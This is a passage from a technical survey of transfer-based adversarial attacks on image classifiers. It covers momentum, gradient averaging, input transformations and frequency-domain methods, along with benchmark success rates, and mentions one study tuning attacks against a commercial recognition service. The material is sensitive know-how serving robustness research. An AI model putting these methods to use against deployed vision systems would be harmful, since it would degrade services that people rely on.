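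$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t),\, y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

Clipping keeps every pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Many papers call the whole iterative procedure projected gradient descent (PGD), where "projection" refers to the clipping. PGD often starts from a random point within the bound instead of from the clean image.

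The usual step size is $\varepsilon/T$, which is 1.6 for a bound of 16 and ten steps, so a pixel value reaches the bound only if all ten steps go in the same direction. A value that goes up seven times and down three times ends 6.4 above its original. I-FGSM therefore leaves many pixel values well inside the bound, whereas FGSM moves all of them to the bound, so perturbations with the same $\varepsilon$ can differ a lot in L2 norm. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and, for a bound of 16, twenty steps, so a pixel value could reach the bound after sixteen steps in the same direction.

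I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the benchmark's images, twice the rate of FGSM, but it fooled VGG-16 and ViT less often than FGSM did.

### Why plain iteration fits the surrogate too closely

Kurakin and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they transferred images between two copies of Inception-v3. FGSM caused a 65% error rate on the surrogate, the basic iterative attack 78%, and the iterative attack towards the least likely label 100%. Among the images that fooled the surrogate, those made with FGSM transferred most often and those made with the least-likely-label attack transferred least often. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one network, but did not test this.

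"Overfitting" normally describes a network that has learned accidents of its training images. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023, revised 2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues draw a parallel with transferable attacks, in which the surrogate network corresponds to the training data. The attacker optimises a perturbation on the surrogate and wants it to work on other networks, much as a developer trains a network on one set of images and wants it to work on new ones.

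Wu and colleagues found that surrogates' losses are rough, which is consistent with this account. Part of a surrogate's gradient is shared with other networks, and part comes from bumps in its own loss surface. I-FGSM follows both parts equally readily, whereas FGSM can't follow the bumps because it computes only one gradient.

The size of the perturbation probably also matters. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the bound from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the second copy rose by more than 20%. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full bound and I-FGSM does not, so some of FGSM's advantage may come from its larger perturbation. The benchmark does not separate this effect from overfitting.

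### Momentum

The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), the baseline attack in the opening example of this report, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of that total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. At $\mu = 0$ the attack reduces to I-FGSM, and at the usual setting of $\mu = 1$ the whole total is kept. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, gives every step equal weight. Without this division, later gradients would tend to dominate, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is tiny when the network assigns the right label a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls.

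In a simplified example with one pixel, a bound of 16, four steps of 4 and no normalisation, we can assume that the pixel's successive gradients are +3, −2, +3 and −2 whichever attack is running.

| Step | Gradient | Change so far, plain steps | Running total | Change so far, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +4 | 3 | +4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | +8 |
| 3 | +3 | +4 | 4 | +12 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | +16 |

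Plain sign steps move the pixel up and down and leave it where it started. With momentum, the running total stays positive, so the pixel moves to the bound. The four gradients consist of a steady +0.5 with a swing of 2.5 either side. In the total, the swings offset each other while the steady part accumulates. This helps the attack transfer if other networks share the steady part. However, $\mu$ must be large enough to keep the total positive. With $\mu = 0.5$, the totals are 3, −0.5, 2.75 and −0.625, and the pixel ends at 0 again.

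Momentum can also let a bad first gradient determine the direction of later steps. With gradients of +3, −1, −1 and −0.5, the running totals are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. All are positive, so the pixel again ends at +16, although three of its four gradients were negative. Without momentum, it would have ended at −8.

In both cases momentum leaves the pixel at the edge of the bound. A larger perturbation within the same $\varepsilon$ should transfer better simply because it is larger, so part of momentum's gain over plain iteration in the benchmark probably comes from size rather than a better direction. Larger perturbations are also easier to see. Momentum images were further from the originals than PGD images on all five similarity measures that Zhao and colleagues used.

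A refinement called NI-FGSM computes the gradient ahead of the current image, at $x_t + \alpha\mu g_t$, the point where the accumulated momentum would move it. It scored 66.5% on VGG-16 but only 15.4% on ViT. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of past gradients used to set the look-ahead point from one to a hundred. Transfer fell as the number grew, so using only the most recent gradient worked best.

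### Averaging the gradient around the image

Momentum averages gradients along the path that the attack happens to take. Variance tuning averages them over random points around the current image. It defines the gradient variance $V$ as the difference between the mean gradient in the neighbourhood and the gradient at the point itself:

$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_{x'} L(f_s(x'), y)\big] - \nabla_{x} L(f_s(x_t), y)$$

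The attacker adds $V$ to the ordinary gradient before updating the momentum. As Wang and colleagues write the rule, the gradient at $x_t$ cancels, leaving only the mean gradient over the neighbourhood, which the attacker estimates from a sample of points. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) lists 20 points for its baseline, and the usual range for the random noise is 1.5 times the bound, or 24 grey levels.

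Averaging gradients from 20 nearby points shrinks the part specific to the surrogate and leaves the part shared with other models untouched. If the surrogate-specific part were independent from one point to another, it would shrink by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. Gradients at nearby points are not independent, so the true factor is smaller. Variance tuning still more than doubled the success rate of MI-FGSM on ViT, from 14.5% to 31.9%, and raised it to 70.8% on VGG-16.

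The gradient relevance attack (GRA) also averages over neighbouring points. Unlike momentum, it shrinks a pixel's next updates when the sign of that pixel's update flips between two successive steps. GRA scored 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT.

### The search for flat regions of the loss

Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks within the bound. The first reaches 10 but drops to 1 a short distance away. The second reaches 8 and is still 7 at the same distance. An attacker who only maximizes the surrogate's loss will pick the first. If the victim's loss has the same shape but is shifted by that distance, the first perturbation produces a loss of 1 on the victim and the second a loss of 7. Flatness methods are designed to find peaks like the second.

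Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) does this by adding an inner search to each step. The search looks for the small extra change that lowers the surrogate's loss the most, and the attacker then raises the loss at that worst point. In the example, the worst value near the flat peak is 7, compared with 1 near the other peak, so RAP favors the flat one. RAP reached 87.8% on VGG-16, well above variance tuning, but only 23.8% on ViT, well below it.

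The penalising gradient norm attack (PGN) treats the steepness of the loss as the thing to avoid. It looks for an image where the loss is high and the gradient small, which amounts to maximising $L - \lambda\|\nabla L\|$. The gradient of the second term involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which for a 224 by 224 colour image would have about 22.7 billion entries. However, the attacker needs only the product of the Hessian $H$ with one direction $v$, the direction of the gradient, and can estimate it from two gradients a distance $h$ apart:

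$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(x) - \nabla L(x - hv)}{h}$$

Substituting this into the gradient of $L - \lambda\|\nabla L\|$ gives an update direction of

$$(1-b)\,\nabla L(x) + b\,\nabla L(x - hv), \qquad b = \lambda/h$$

In effect, PGN mixes the gradient at a point with the gradient slightly further down the slope. With the common setting of $b = 0.5$, the two gradients count equally. PGN does this at 20 random points per step, drawn from a neighbourhood three times as wide as the bound. It scored 88.7% on VGG-16 and 50.1% on ViT.

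The best attack in the benchmark's gradient-based category is maximin expected flatness (MEF), at 95.3% on VGG-16 and 68.4% on ViT. Like RAP, it has an inner search for places where the nearby loss is low and an outer search that raises the loss there. It estimates the worst neighbourhoods by sampling and saves computation by reusing the outer search's gradients in the inner one.

It is less clear that flatness itself explains PGN's results. The GNP attack uses a penalty very similar to PGN's but doesn't average over sampled points, and it scored much lower than PGN, with 68.9% on VGG-16 and 16.9% on ViT. GRA averages over neighbours without penalizing the gradient norm, and it came within about four points of PGN on both networks. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ in other settings, but it suggests that most of PGN's advantage comes from the averaging.

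### Transforming the image before each gradient

A second family of attacks leaves the update rule alone and changes the image that goes into the surrogate. At each step, the attacker applies a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ and computes

$$g_t = \nabla_x L\big(f_s(\mathcal{T}(x_t)),\, y\big)$$

The chain rule carries the gradient back through the transformation to the original pixels. The attack uses the transformation only to compute the gradient, and the victim receives the perturbed image at its normal size and position. These gradients do little to strengthen a perturbation that works only when each pixel lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters, because the alignment changes from step to step.

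The diverse inputs method (DI) randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size. In Zhao and colleagues' settings, it enlarges the image by up to 10%, with a probability of 0.7 at each step. In the benchmark, adding DI to MI-FGSM raised the success rate from 57.9% to 71.0% on VGG-16 and from 14.5% to 27.5% on ViT.

The translation-invariant method (TI) aims for a perturbation that works on shifted copies of the image. Averaging the gradients of many shifted copies would be slow, so TI computes one gradient and smooths it with a Gaussian kernel. This works if the network responds to a shifted image much as it does to the original. The gradient for the shifted image is then roughly the original gradient, shifted, so averaging over many shifts is the same as blurring a single gradient.

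Two studies disagree on whether TI helps against ordinary networks. In the benchmark, it scored the same as MI-FGSM on VGG-16 (57.9%) and lower on the transformer PiT (16.5% against 22.5%). Zhao and colleagues, who list random shifts of up to two pixels as their setting for TI, found it second only to DI among five attacks of this kind. The two studies may well have tested different attacks under the same name, since Wang and colleagues describe the version that blurs.

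Other transformations change the pixel values instead of their positions. The scale-invariant method (SI) divides the image's pixel values by successive powers of two and averages the gradients of the resulting copies. *Admix* (2021) also adds an image from another category at 20% strength, while keeping the original label in the loss. It uses three such images and five scaled copies of each mixture, so it computes 15 gradients per step. Without the added images, it is the same as SI. SI scored 70.2% on VGG-16 and 24.5% on ViT, while Admix scored 79.9% and 32.5%.

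More recent attacks transform parts of the image separately:

- Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, shuffles them and rotates each by a random angle. A typical setting is 20 shuffled copies per step and a rotation range of 24 degrees.
- The structure invariant attack (SIA) also cuts the image into blocks, but leaves them in place and applies a different random transformation to each.
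- DeCoWA bends the image elastically, as if someone had printed it on a rubber sheet, with a constraint on how far the warping may go.
- OPS applies a variety of transformation operators and adds random perturbations to the adversarial image as well.

Spectrum simulation, which makes its random changes to the image's frequencies, belongs with the frequency-domain attacks.

Local transformations generally did better in the benchmark than those applied uniformly to the whole image. DeCoWA fooled its own surrogate on only 92.6% of images but VGG-16 on 98.7%, so a perturbation that is slightly less effective against the surrogate can evidently be more effective against another network.

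### What the benchmark measured

All figures in this table are success rates in per cent. The last column is the mean over the seven undefended victim models, three convolutional networks and four transformers. Every attack except FGSM took ten steps.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | VGG-16 | ViT | Mean of seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 28.5 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
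| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 34.3 |
| Variance tuning | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 54.6 |
| PGN | 98.7 | 88.7 | 50.1 | 75.7 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| TI | 97.8 | 57.9 | 15.3 | 31.1 |
| DI | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 50.9 |
| Admix | 100.0 | 79.9 | 32.5 | 61.1 |
| SIA | 99.4 | 94.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| DeCoWA | 92.6 | 98.7 | 59.8 | 81.8 |
| BSR | 99.0 | 96.8 | 54.3 | 84.5 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.5 |

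The white-box column gives almost no information about transfer. I-FGSM and OPS both fool ResNet-50 almost every time, but their mean success rates on other networks are 19.6% and 96.5%, respectively. VGG-16 results no longer distinguish the strongest attacks either, since four of them score above 95%. Those attacks still differ on ViT, where OPS leads MEF by 22 points.

Wang and colleagues also publish an average for each attack, but it can mislead because it is the mean of 13 columns, one of which is the white-box result on ResNet-50 and five of which are defences. FGSM and I-FGSM look nearly equal in the published averages, at 30.3% and 27.7%, but without the ResNet-50 column their averages are 28.7% and 21.7%. Including the defences also affects the rankings. DeCoWA is just ahead of BSR in the published average, but BSR is ahead by nearly three points on the undefended victims.

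Absolute rates do not carry over well from one study to another. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same bound, Zhao and colleagues measured 72.7% for PGD and 78.1% for momentum on VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. Plain iteration was only about five points behind momentum, compared with 21 in the benchmark, even though they used only images that VGG-19 classified correctly when clean. Different step settings or different training of the networks could explain this. Wang and colleagues point out that newer versions of the standard ResNet weights are more robust than the old ones, and recommend that researchers use the newer versions.

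The benchmark is more useful for comparing attacks under the same conditions. Several attacks that came after variance tuning performed worse than it. One of them, AI-FGTM, had a lower published average than plain MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to papers comparing new attacks with weak or unsuitable baselines.

### Comparing attacks with equal numbers of copies

DI does worse than variance tuning and Admix in the table, but Zhao and colleagues ranked it first among DI, TI, SI, variance tuning and Admix. The results differ mainly because of how many randomly altered copies of the image each attack uses per step. The attack computes a gradient for each copy and averages the gradients. Zhao and colleagues count variance tuning as an input transformation too, since its random neighbours are copies of the image with added noise.

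Their comparison used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim:

| Attack | Copies per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| Variance tuning | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

Variance tuning appears to improve on single-copy DI by three points, but it is almost eight points behind DI when both use 20 copies. Every attack tested improved with more copies, so a new method that uses more copies than its baseline has an advantage regardless of how good its transformation is.

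Wang and colleagues give the copy counts only in their released code, but they also tested DEM, which is close to a multi-copy DI because it averages the gradients of several copies resized by different factors. Its published average is 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for DI, 52.7% for variance tuning and 56.6% for Admix. The DI result is therefore very probably for an attack with one copy per step, whereas its rivals normally use 15 or 20. If so, the two studies mostly agree. Some of DEM's gain may come from its resizing factors, which also differ from DI's.

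The two studies still differ in that Zhao and colleagues ran each attack with its core technique alone, while the benchmark adds DI and Admix to MI-FGSM. This probably matters little in general, since the order of the attacks stayed largely the same when Zhao and colleagues combined them with momentum. It may matter more for Admix. The original Admix includes SI's five scaled copies, which a version cut down to its core technique would presumably lose, so the weak Admix in Zhao and colleagues' study and the stronger one in the benchmark may not be the same attack.

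DI's lead also depends on the victim. A larger test used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with five copies and 50 steps. DI fooled VGG-19 on 99.1% of images, compared with 92.5% for variance tuning and 83.5% for Admix. On ViT, the rates were 36.9%, 35.9% and 26.5%, respectively. DI's one-point lead over variance tuning on ViT is within the variation expected by chance, since the standard deviation for attacks with a random element reached 1.3 points in repeated runs on 1,000 images.

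Zhao and colleagues explain the ranking by input diversity, measured as how much a transformation changes the surrogate's score for its top label. The diversity was 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TI, 0.00039 for SI, 0.000091 for variance tuning and −0.035 for Admix. The highest and lowest values fit this explanation, but those in between do not. TI has less than a hundredth of DI's diversity yet transfers almost as well, and variance tuning transfers better than SI despite its lower diversity. The comparison covers only five attacks, so the measure is at best a partial guide to transferability.

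Other papers lend some support to their simpler observation that moving pixels works better than changing their values. Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2022), in the supplement to *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, also found geometric transformations more effective than most colour-based ones, with scaling as the exception. The results for BSR, a purely geometric attack, are consistent with this. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023), perturbations made on Inception-v3 with BSR fooled three other standard networks 90.5% to 96.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% to 82.2% for Admix.

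The claim that DI outperforms all its successors holds only for the successors that Zhao and colleagues tested, none of which is more recent than 2021. DEM's mean on the seven undefended victims is 76.4%, and SIA, DeCoWA, BSR and OPS all exceed it. It is not known how much of their lead would remain if the attacks were compared using equal numbers of copies. Using twenty copies over ten steps requires 200 gradients per image. MI-FGSM requires ten, and PGN, which computes two gradients at each of 20 points, requires about 400. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks improve transfer by using more computation in this way, and they ask researchers to report how much they use.

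### How many steps to take

Attackers can also use extra computation to run more steps, but with momentum attacks this can reduce transfer. Zhao and colleagues plotted transfer against the number of steps for MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and a variant that looks ahead along the last gradient only. All three levelled off within ten steps. Further steps did not reliably raise the success rate and sometimes lowered it. The same happened with ViT as the victim.

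The overfitting account would predict this. Momentum takes many pixel values to the bound early on, so later steps can only adjust the perturbation using gradients from a surrogate that it already fools. Those adjustments can raise the surrogate's loss without raising other models' loss. Targeted attacks are a partial exception. MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM never exceeded 3% targeted success and still declined with more steps, but the variant that looks ahead along the last gradient eventually reached 9.4% on average.

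Attacks that transform the image, by contrast, were still improving after the few steps that most papers allow, so Zhao and colleagues gave them 50 steps and the momentum attacks ten. The extra steps probably help because each one uses a fresh random view of the image, which makes the perturbation less likely to overfit to one network. The benchmark's uniform ten steps may therefore understate what some of these attacks can do, but it is hard to say by how much because the benchmark runs most of them on top of MI-FGSM.

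*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found a similar split when it tuned attacks against Google's commercial image-recognition service. I-FGSM, which does no averaging, did best with only two steps, while the paper used five for MI-FGSM and 32 for variance tuning with 15 copies. Zhao and colleagues recommend that researchers plot success against the number of steps for every attack they compare, because at any fixed number, one attack may not yet have converged while another has begun to overfit.

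## Attacks that work in the frequency domain

The attacks in the previous section move, scale or mix pixels. Frequency-domain attacks instead rewrite the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and work on those patterns. Some alter the patterns only to get better gradients, some confine the perturbation to a chosen range of patterns, and some limit how much the strength of each pattern may change.

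### The discrete cosine transform

Most of these attacks use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the same transform that JPEG compression applies to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It replaces the block's 64 pixel values $x(n_1, n_2)$ with 64 coefficients $X(k_1, k_2)$. The orthonormal version, as set out by Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, is

$$X(k_1,k_2)=\sum_{n_1=0}^{7}\sum_{n_2=0}^{7} x(n_1,n_2)\,c_{k_1}(n_1)\,c_{k_2}(n_2), \qquad c_0(n)=\sqrt{\tfrac18}, \quad c_k(n)=\tfrac12\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{16} \ \text{ for } k\ge 1$$

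Each coefficient is the amount of one pattern in the block. The pattern for (0, 0) is flat, and higher values of $k_1$ and $k_2$ give finer waves down and across the block. "Orthonormal" means every pattern has an L2 length of 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding the results gives back the original block exactly.

Suppose an attacker adds 8 to the coefficient (0, 0). The flat pattern has the value 1/8 everywhere, so all 64 pixel values rise by exactly 1. If the attacker adds 8 to the coefficient (7, 7) instead, the change alternates in sign from each pixel to the next, like a chessboard, and is strongest in the middle of the block. The four central pixels change by about 1.9, two up and two down, while the corner pixels change by less than 0.1. These are the changes along one of the two middle rows:

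| Coefficient raised by 8 | Pixel 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the lowest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (7, 7), the highest | −0.4 | 1.1 | −1.6 | 1.9 | −1.9 | 1.6 | −1.1 | 0.4 |

Both changes have an L2 norm of 8 over the whole block, but one makes the block slightly brighter and the other adds a fine texture whose peak change is nearly twice as large.

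An L∞ limit on pixels therefore restricts the highest-frequency coefficient more than the lowest-frequency one. With a limit of 16, an attacker who changes only one coefficient can move the lowest by up to 128 but the highest by only about 67. If the limit is instead on coefficients, and each of the 64 may change by up to 8, their effects can add up to a change of about 56 at a single pixel.

An L2 limit is the same for pixels and DCT coefficients, because an orthonormal transform preserves length. The gradient with respect to the coefficients is the DCT of the pixel gradient. Plain gradient steps under an L2 limit therefore produce the same perturbed image in either case. To get a different result, the attacker has to do something that the transform does not preserve, such as multiplying frequencies by different random factors, deleting some of them, or giving each coefficient its own limit.

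### Spectrum simulation

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, introduced spectrum simulation, the best-known attack that uses frequencies only while it computes gradients. It passes the surrogate a randomly altered image:

$$\mathcal{T}(x)=\mathcal{D}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{D}(x+\xi)\odot M\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the DCT, $\mathcal{D}^{-1}$ its inverse, $\xi$ random noise, $M$ a set of random factors, one for each coefficient, and $\odot$ means that each coefficient is multiplied by its own factor. One step of the attack works as follows:

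1. Add Gaussian noise to the current image, with a standard deviation of 16 grey levels.
2. Take the DCT of the whole image, one colour channel at a time.
3. Multiply each coefficient by its own random factor between 0.5 and 1.5.
4. Invert the DCT, give the resulting image to the surrogate, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
5. Repeat this with fresh random numbers until there are 20 gradients, and average them.
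6. Move every pixel value by 1.6 in the direction of the average gradient's sign, and clip the result to within 16 of the original image.

The attack consists of ten such steps. The last step is the same as in I-FGSM, and the perturbation stays within the usual L∞ limit on pixels. The victim model never receives an image with rescaled frequencies.

Only the third step needs the frequency domain. Gaussian noise remains Gaussian, with the same strength, under an orthonormal transform, so the first step produces the same kind of random neighbour that variance tuning uses. If all the factors in $M$ were equal, the third step would only make the image brighter or darker, much as the scale-invariant method does. Spectrum simulation extends that idea by giving each frequency its own factor.

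The lowest-frequency coefficient of a 299 by 299 image is 299 times the average pixel value. Multiplying it by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 can therefore move a colour channel's average from 120 to anywhere between 60 and 180. This probably explains why Long and colleagues found that the transformed images differed from the originals in colour but kept their content.

They justify the method with what they call a spectrum saliency map, the gradient of the loss with respect to each DCT coefficient. The average maps of four networks looked clearly different, so the networks seemed to depend on different frequencies. When they averaged one network's map over many randomly transformed images, the result covered nearly all the frequencies that mattered to the others. The maps for the scale-invariant method and Admix covered fewer. This suggests that random rescaling can replace a set of different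 surrogates, which an attacker would otherwise have to find or train.

Long and colleagues also offer a proof that the transformation produces diverse maps. The proof shows that the new map differs from the old one by an added term and by the random factors in $M$, but not that it is closer to any particular victim model's map, as transfer requires. The case for spectrum simulation therefore rests on its measured success rates.

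### What spectrum simulation gains from the transform

In 2022, Long and colleagues tested the role of the DCT by removing it, so that the random factors multiplied pixel values instead of DCT coefficients. Everything else stayed the same. The version with the DCT transferred better from all four surrogates they tried. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it led by an average of 15.0 percentage points across six ordinary networks.

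One of those six networks was the surrogate, which the full attack fooled on 99.7% of images. If the reduced version did about as well on the surrogate, the gain on the other five networks was around 18 points. This is good evidence that rescaling frequencies works better than rescaling individual pixels, but random pixel factors are a weak baseline because they add a speckle that no natural image contains. The stronger pixel-space attacks resize, warp or rearrange the image instead.

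The attack by Long and colleagues also transferred better with larger DCT blocks. It was less successful with 8 by 8 blocks, the size JPEG uses, and most successful when a single block covered the whole image. This may be partly because scaling a whole-image coefficient changes one wave across the entire picture, while scaling the coefficients of small blocks by separate factors also creates jumps at the block edges.

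Spectrum simulation also averages 20 gradients per step. Variance tuning does the same, so it is a fairer comparison than MI-FGSM. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and momentum added to all three attacks, the mean success rate on the five other networks was 83.9% for spectrum simulation, 67.5% for variance tuning and 45.4% for MI-FGSM. Spectrum simulation did worst with one transformed copy per step, and the gains from adding more copies slowed beyond 20.

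The transform takes fairly little computing time. On one graphics card, Long and colleagues needed 3.78 seconds per image with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, and the DCT and its inverse took 0.58 seconds of that. With the faster Inception-v3, the transforms took 0.60 seconds, about a third of the total.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues measured spectrum simulation again, on top of MI-FGSM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It fooled VGG-16 on 88.8% of images and ViT on 50.7%, far more than MI-FGSM alone. The benchmark includes several other attacks that use frequencies, all with the same pixel limit of 16:

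| Attack | Use of frequencies | VGG-16 | ViT | Mean of seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | none | 57.9 | 14.5 | 34.3 |
| FAP | optimises the perturbation on selected frequencies | 68.4 | 16.0 | 40.8 |
| GE-AdvGAN | trains a generator on images altered in frequency | 90.1 | 18.1 | 50.7 |
| CMF | mixes low-frequency features inside the surrogate | 85.3 | 37.5 | 62.7 |
| MFI | adds other images' high frequencies before each gradient | 84.6 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
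| Spectrum simulation | rescales frequencies before each gradient | 88.8 | 50.7 | 75.6 |
| FGSRA | averages gradients over neighbours in frequency | 89.7 | 45.7 | 75.8 |

The three strongest attacks in the table all use frequencies to vary the images from which they take gradients. The attack that concentrates the perturbation on selected frequencies gains only 6.5 points over MI-FGSM on average. The comparison is only suggestive, because it includes just one attack of this second kind, comes from one benchmark, and involves attacks that differ in more than their use of frequencies.

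Spectrum simulation is still a strong attack, but an attack can transfer well without using the frequency domain. Spectrum simulation's mean of 75.6% is about the same as those of two pixel-space attacks, PGN (75.7%) and DEM (76.4%), and block shuffle and rotation reached 84.5%. The best later pixel transformations contradict Long and colleagues' argument that transforming pixels does not make the simulated surrogates diverse enough. Their argument was reasonable for the scale-invariant method and Admix, the two pixel transformations whose maps they plotted.

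### Perturbations confined to a band

A second design restricts the perturbation itself to a range of frequencies, or band. The attacker works with an unrestricted pattern $v$ and keeps only part of its spectrum:

$$\delta=\mathcal{D}^{-1}\big(m\odot\mathcal{D}(v)\big)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for the frequencies in the band and 0 elsewhere, and it limits which frequencies the perturbation given to the victim can contain. Random rescaling with $M$ has a similar formula, but it applies the factors to the surrogate's input, so the finished perturbation can contain any frequency.

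The usual example is the 2019 low-frequency attack of Guo and colleagues, which Deng and Karam describe as a random search over the low frequencies of the DCT. Restricting the search to a smaller band leaves far fewer directions to try. If an attacker keeps the lowest 28 of 224 frequencies in each direction, for example, each colour channel has 784 coefficients to search instead of 50,176. The attack therefore needs fewer queries, but it still queries the victim model, so its success is not transfer in the strict sense and its success rates are not comparable with those of spectrum simulation.

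Guo and colleagues set their limit on pixel values, as did Sharma and colleagues in another low-frequency attack from the same year. The frequency band determines which patterns the perturbation can contain, and the pixel limit how large it can be. Deng and Karam object that perturbations made this way are clearly visible, since people notice low-frequency changes even when their norm is small.

Attackers can also put the mask inside the loss. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, write a large group of frequency attacks in this common form, where $g$ is the gradient that the attacker uses for the next step:

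$$g=\nabla_\delta L\big(f_s(\mathcal{D}^{-1}(\text{mask}(\mathcal{D}(x+\delta)))),\,y\big)$$

The mask can delete a band or multiply the coefficients by random numbers, so the formula also covers spectrum simulation, apart from the added noise. If the mask deletes a band, the chain rule removes that band from the gradient too. But the perturbation may still contain that band, because the usual attack under an L∞ limit keeps only the gradient's sign.

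Taking the sign of a gradient can add higher frequencies. For example, if the gradient across a row of eight pixels is the slowest cosine wave, it falls smoothly from 0.98 to −0.98, but its sign is +1 for the first four pixels and −1 for the last four. Only 82% of this step's squared length is at the original frequency, and the remaining 18% is at higher ones. Clipping pixel values to the bound has a similar effect. An attacker who needs a perturbation strictly inside a frequency band has to filter it again after these operations, or scale the whole perturbation down to fit the bound instead of clipping it.

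### Separate limits for each frequency

The third design limits how much the coefficients can change, so each pixel may no longer stay within a fixed distance of its original value. The usual aim is to allow larger changes at frequencies where people are less likely to notice them. The limits often come from estimates of the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change a viewer can detect.

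Deng and Karam used such limits for universal perturbations, single patterns meant to cause errors on almost any image. They divided the image into 8 by 8 blocks and gave each of the 64 coefficients its own limit, set at twice the estimated JND. An existing method for universal perturbations then ran as before, but with the DCT coefficients clipped instead of the pixels. The limits vary more than tenfold:

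| Coefficient | Limit on the coefficient | Peak pixel change if it moves alone |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the lowest | 34.6 | 4.3 |
| (1, 3), a fairly low one | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| (7, 7), the highest | 68.8 | 16.5 |

They compared their method with the original version, which had an L∞ limit of 10 on pixels. In a white-box test, a perturbation in the middle and high frequencies changed the predicted label of 91.7% of images (the fooling rate), whether or not the original prediction was correct.

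That result is partly due to the size of the allowance. If every middle and high coefficient were at its limit, the root-mean-square change per pixel would be about 22.5 grey levels, while the limit on pixels holds it to 10 at most. A perturbation need not use its whole allowance, but the coefficient limits permit a larger change. Deng and Karam report improvements over the original in both black-box and white-box attacks, and the same caution applies to both.

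*Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) computes a separate perturbation for each image and sets its limits using just-noticeable differences (JNDs). At each step, the attack converts the surrogate's pixel gradient to a gradient for the discrete cosine transform (DCT) coefficients of each 8 by 8 block and multiplies it by each coefficient's JND. It then adds the result to the coefficients and converts them back to pixels. The formal problem requires the change to each coefficient to stay within its JND, but the published algorithm does not clip the changes to enforce this. In practice, the JNDs set the relative sizes of the changes, and the attacker chooses a multiplier that sets their overall size.

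The same paper contains a pixel-space version, in which each pixel has its own JND according to the brightness and texture around it. Comparing the two versions helps separate the effect of a perceptual limit from that of working with frequencies. Wang, Feng and colleagues made all the perturbations on Inception-v3 and tested them on 1,000 photographs that all six victims classified correctly when clean. Three victims had ordinary training and three had adversarial training, which uses perturbed images. The figures are mean success rates in per cent:

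| Attack | Limit | Three ordinary victims | Three adversarially trained victims | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 14 for every pixel | 49.2 | 28.0 | 38.6 |
| Momentum | JND per pixel | 48.8 | 28.7 | 38.8 |
| Momentum | JND per coefficient | 42.3 | 36.7 | 39.5 |
| Diverse inputs | 14 for every pixel | 66.9 | 32.1 | 49.5 |
| Diverse inputs | JND per pixel | 66.5 | 34.1 | 50.3 |
| Diverse inputs | JND per coefficient | 55.2 | 45.8 | 50.5 |

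The average success rates in the last column agree closely because Wang, Feng and colleagues chose the multipliers to match them, so that they could compare image quality at equal success. On ordinary networks, the coefficient version's success rate fell by 7 points with momentum and nearly 12 with diverse inputs, while on adversarially trained networks it rose by about 9 and 14 points. The pixel version stayed close to the baseline on both groups, so the shift seems to come from setting the limits by frequency rather than from using a perceptual limit as such.

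The paper's title describes the improvement in appearance as free, which is fair for an attacker who faces this mix of three ordinary and three adversarially trained victim networks. For an attacker who faces only ordinary networks, the improvement would come with a lower success rate.

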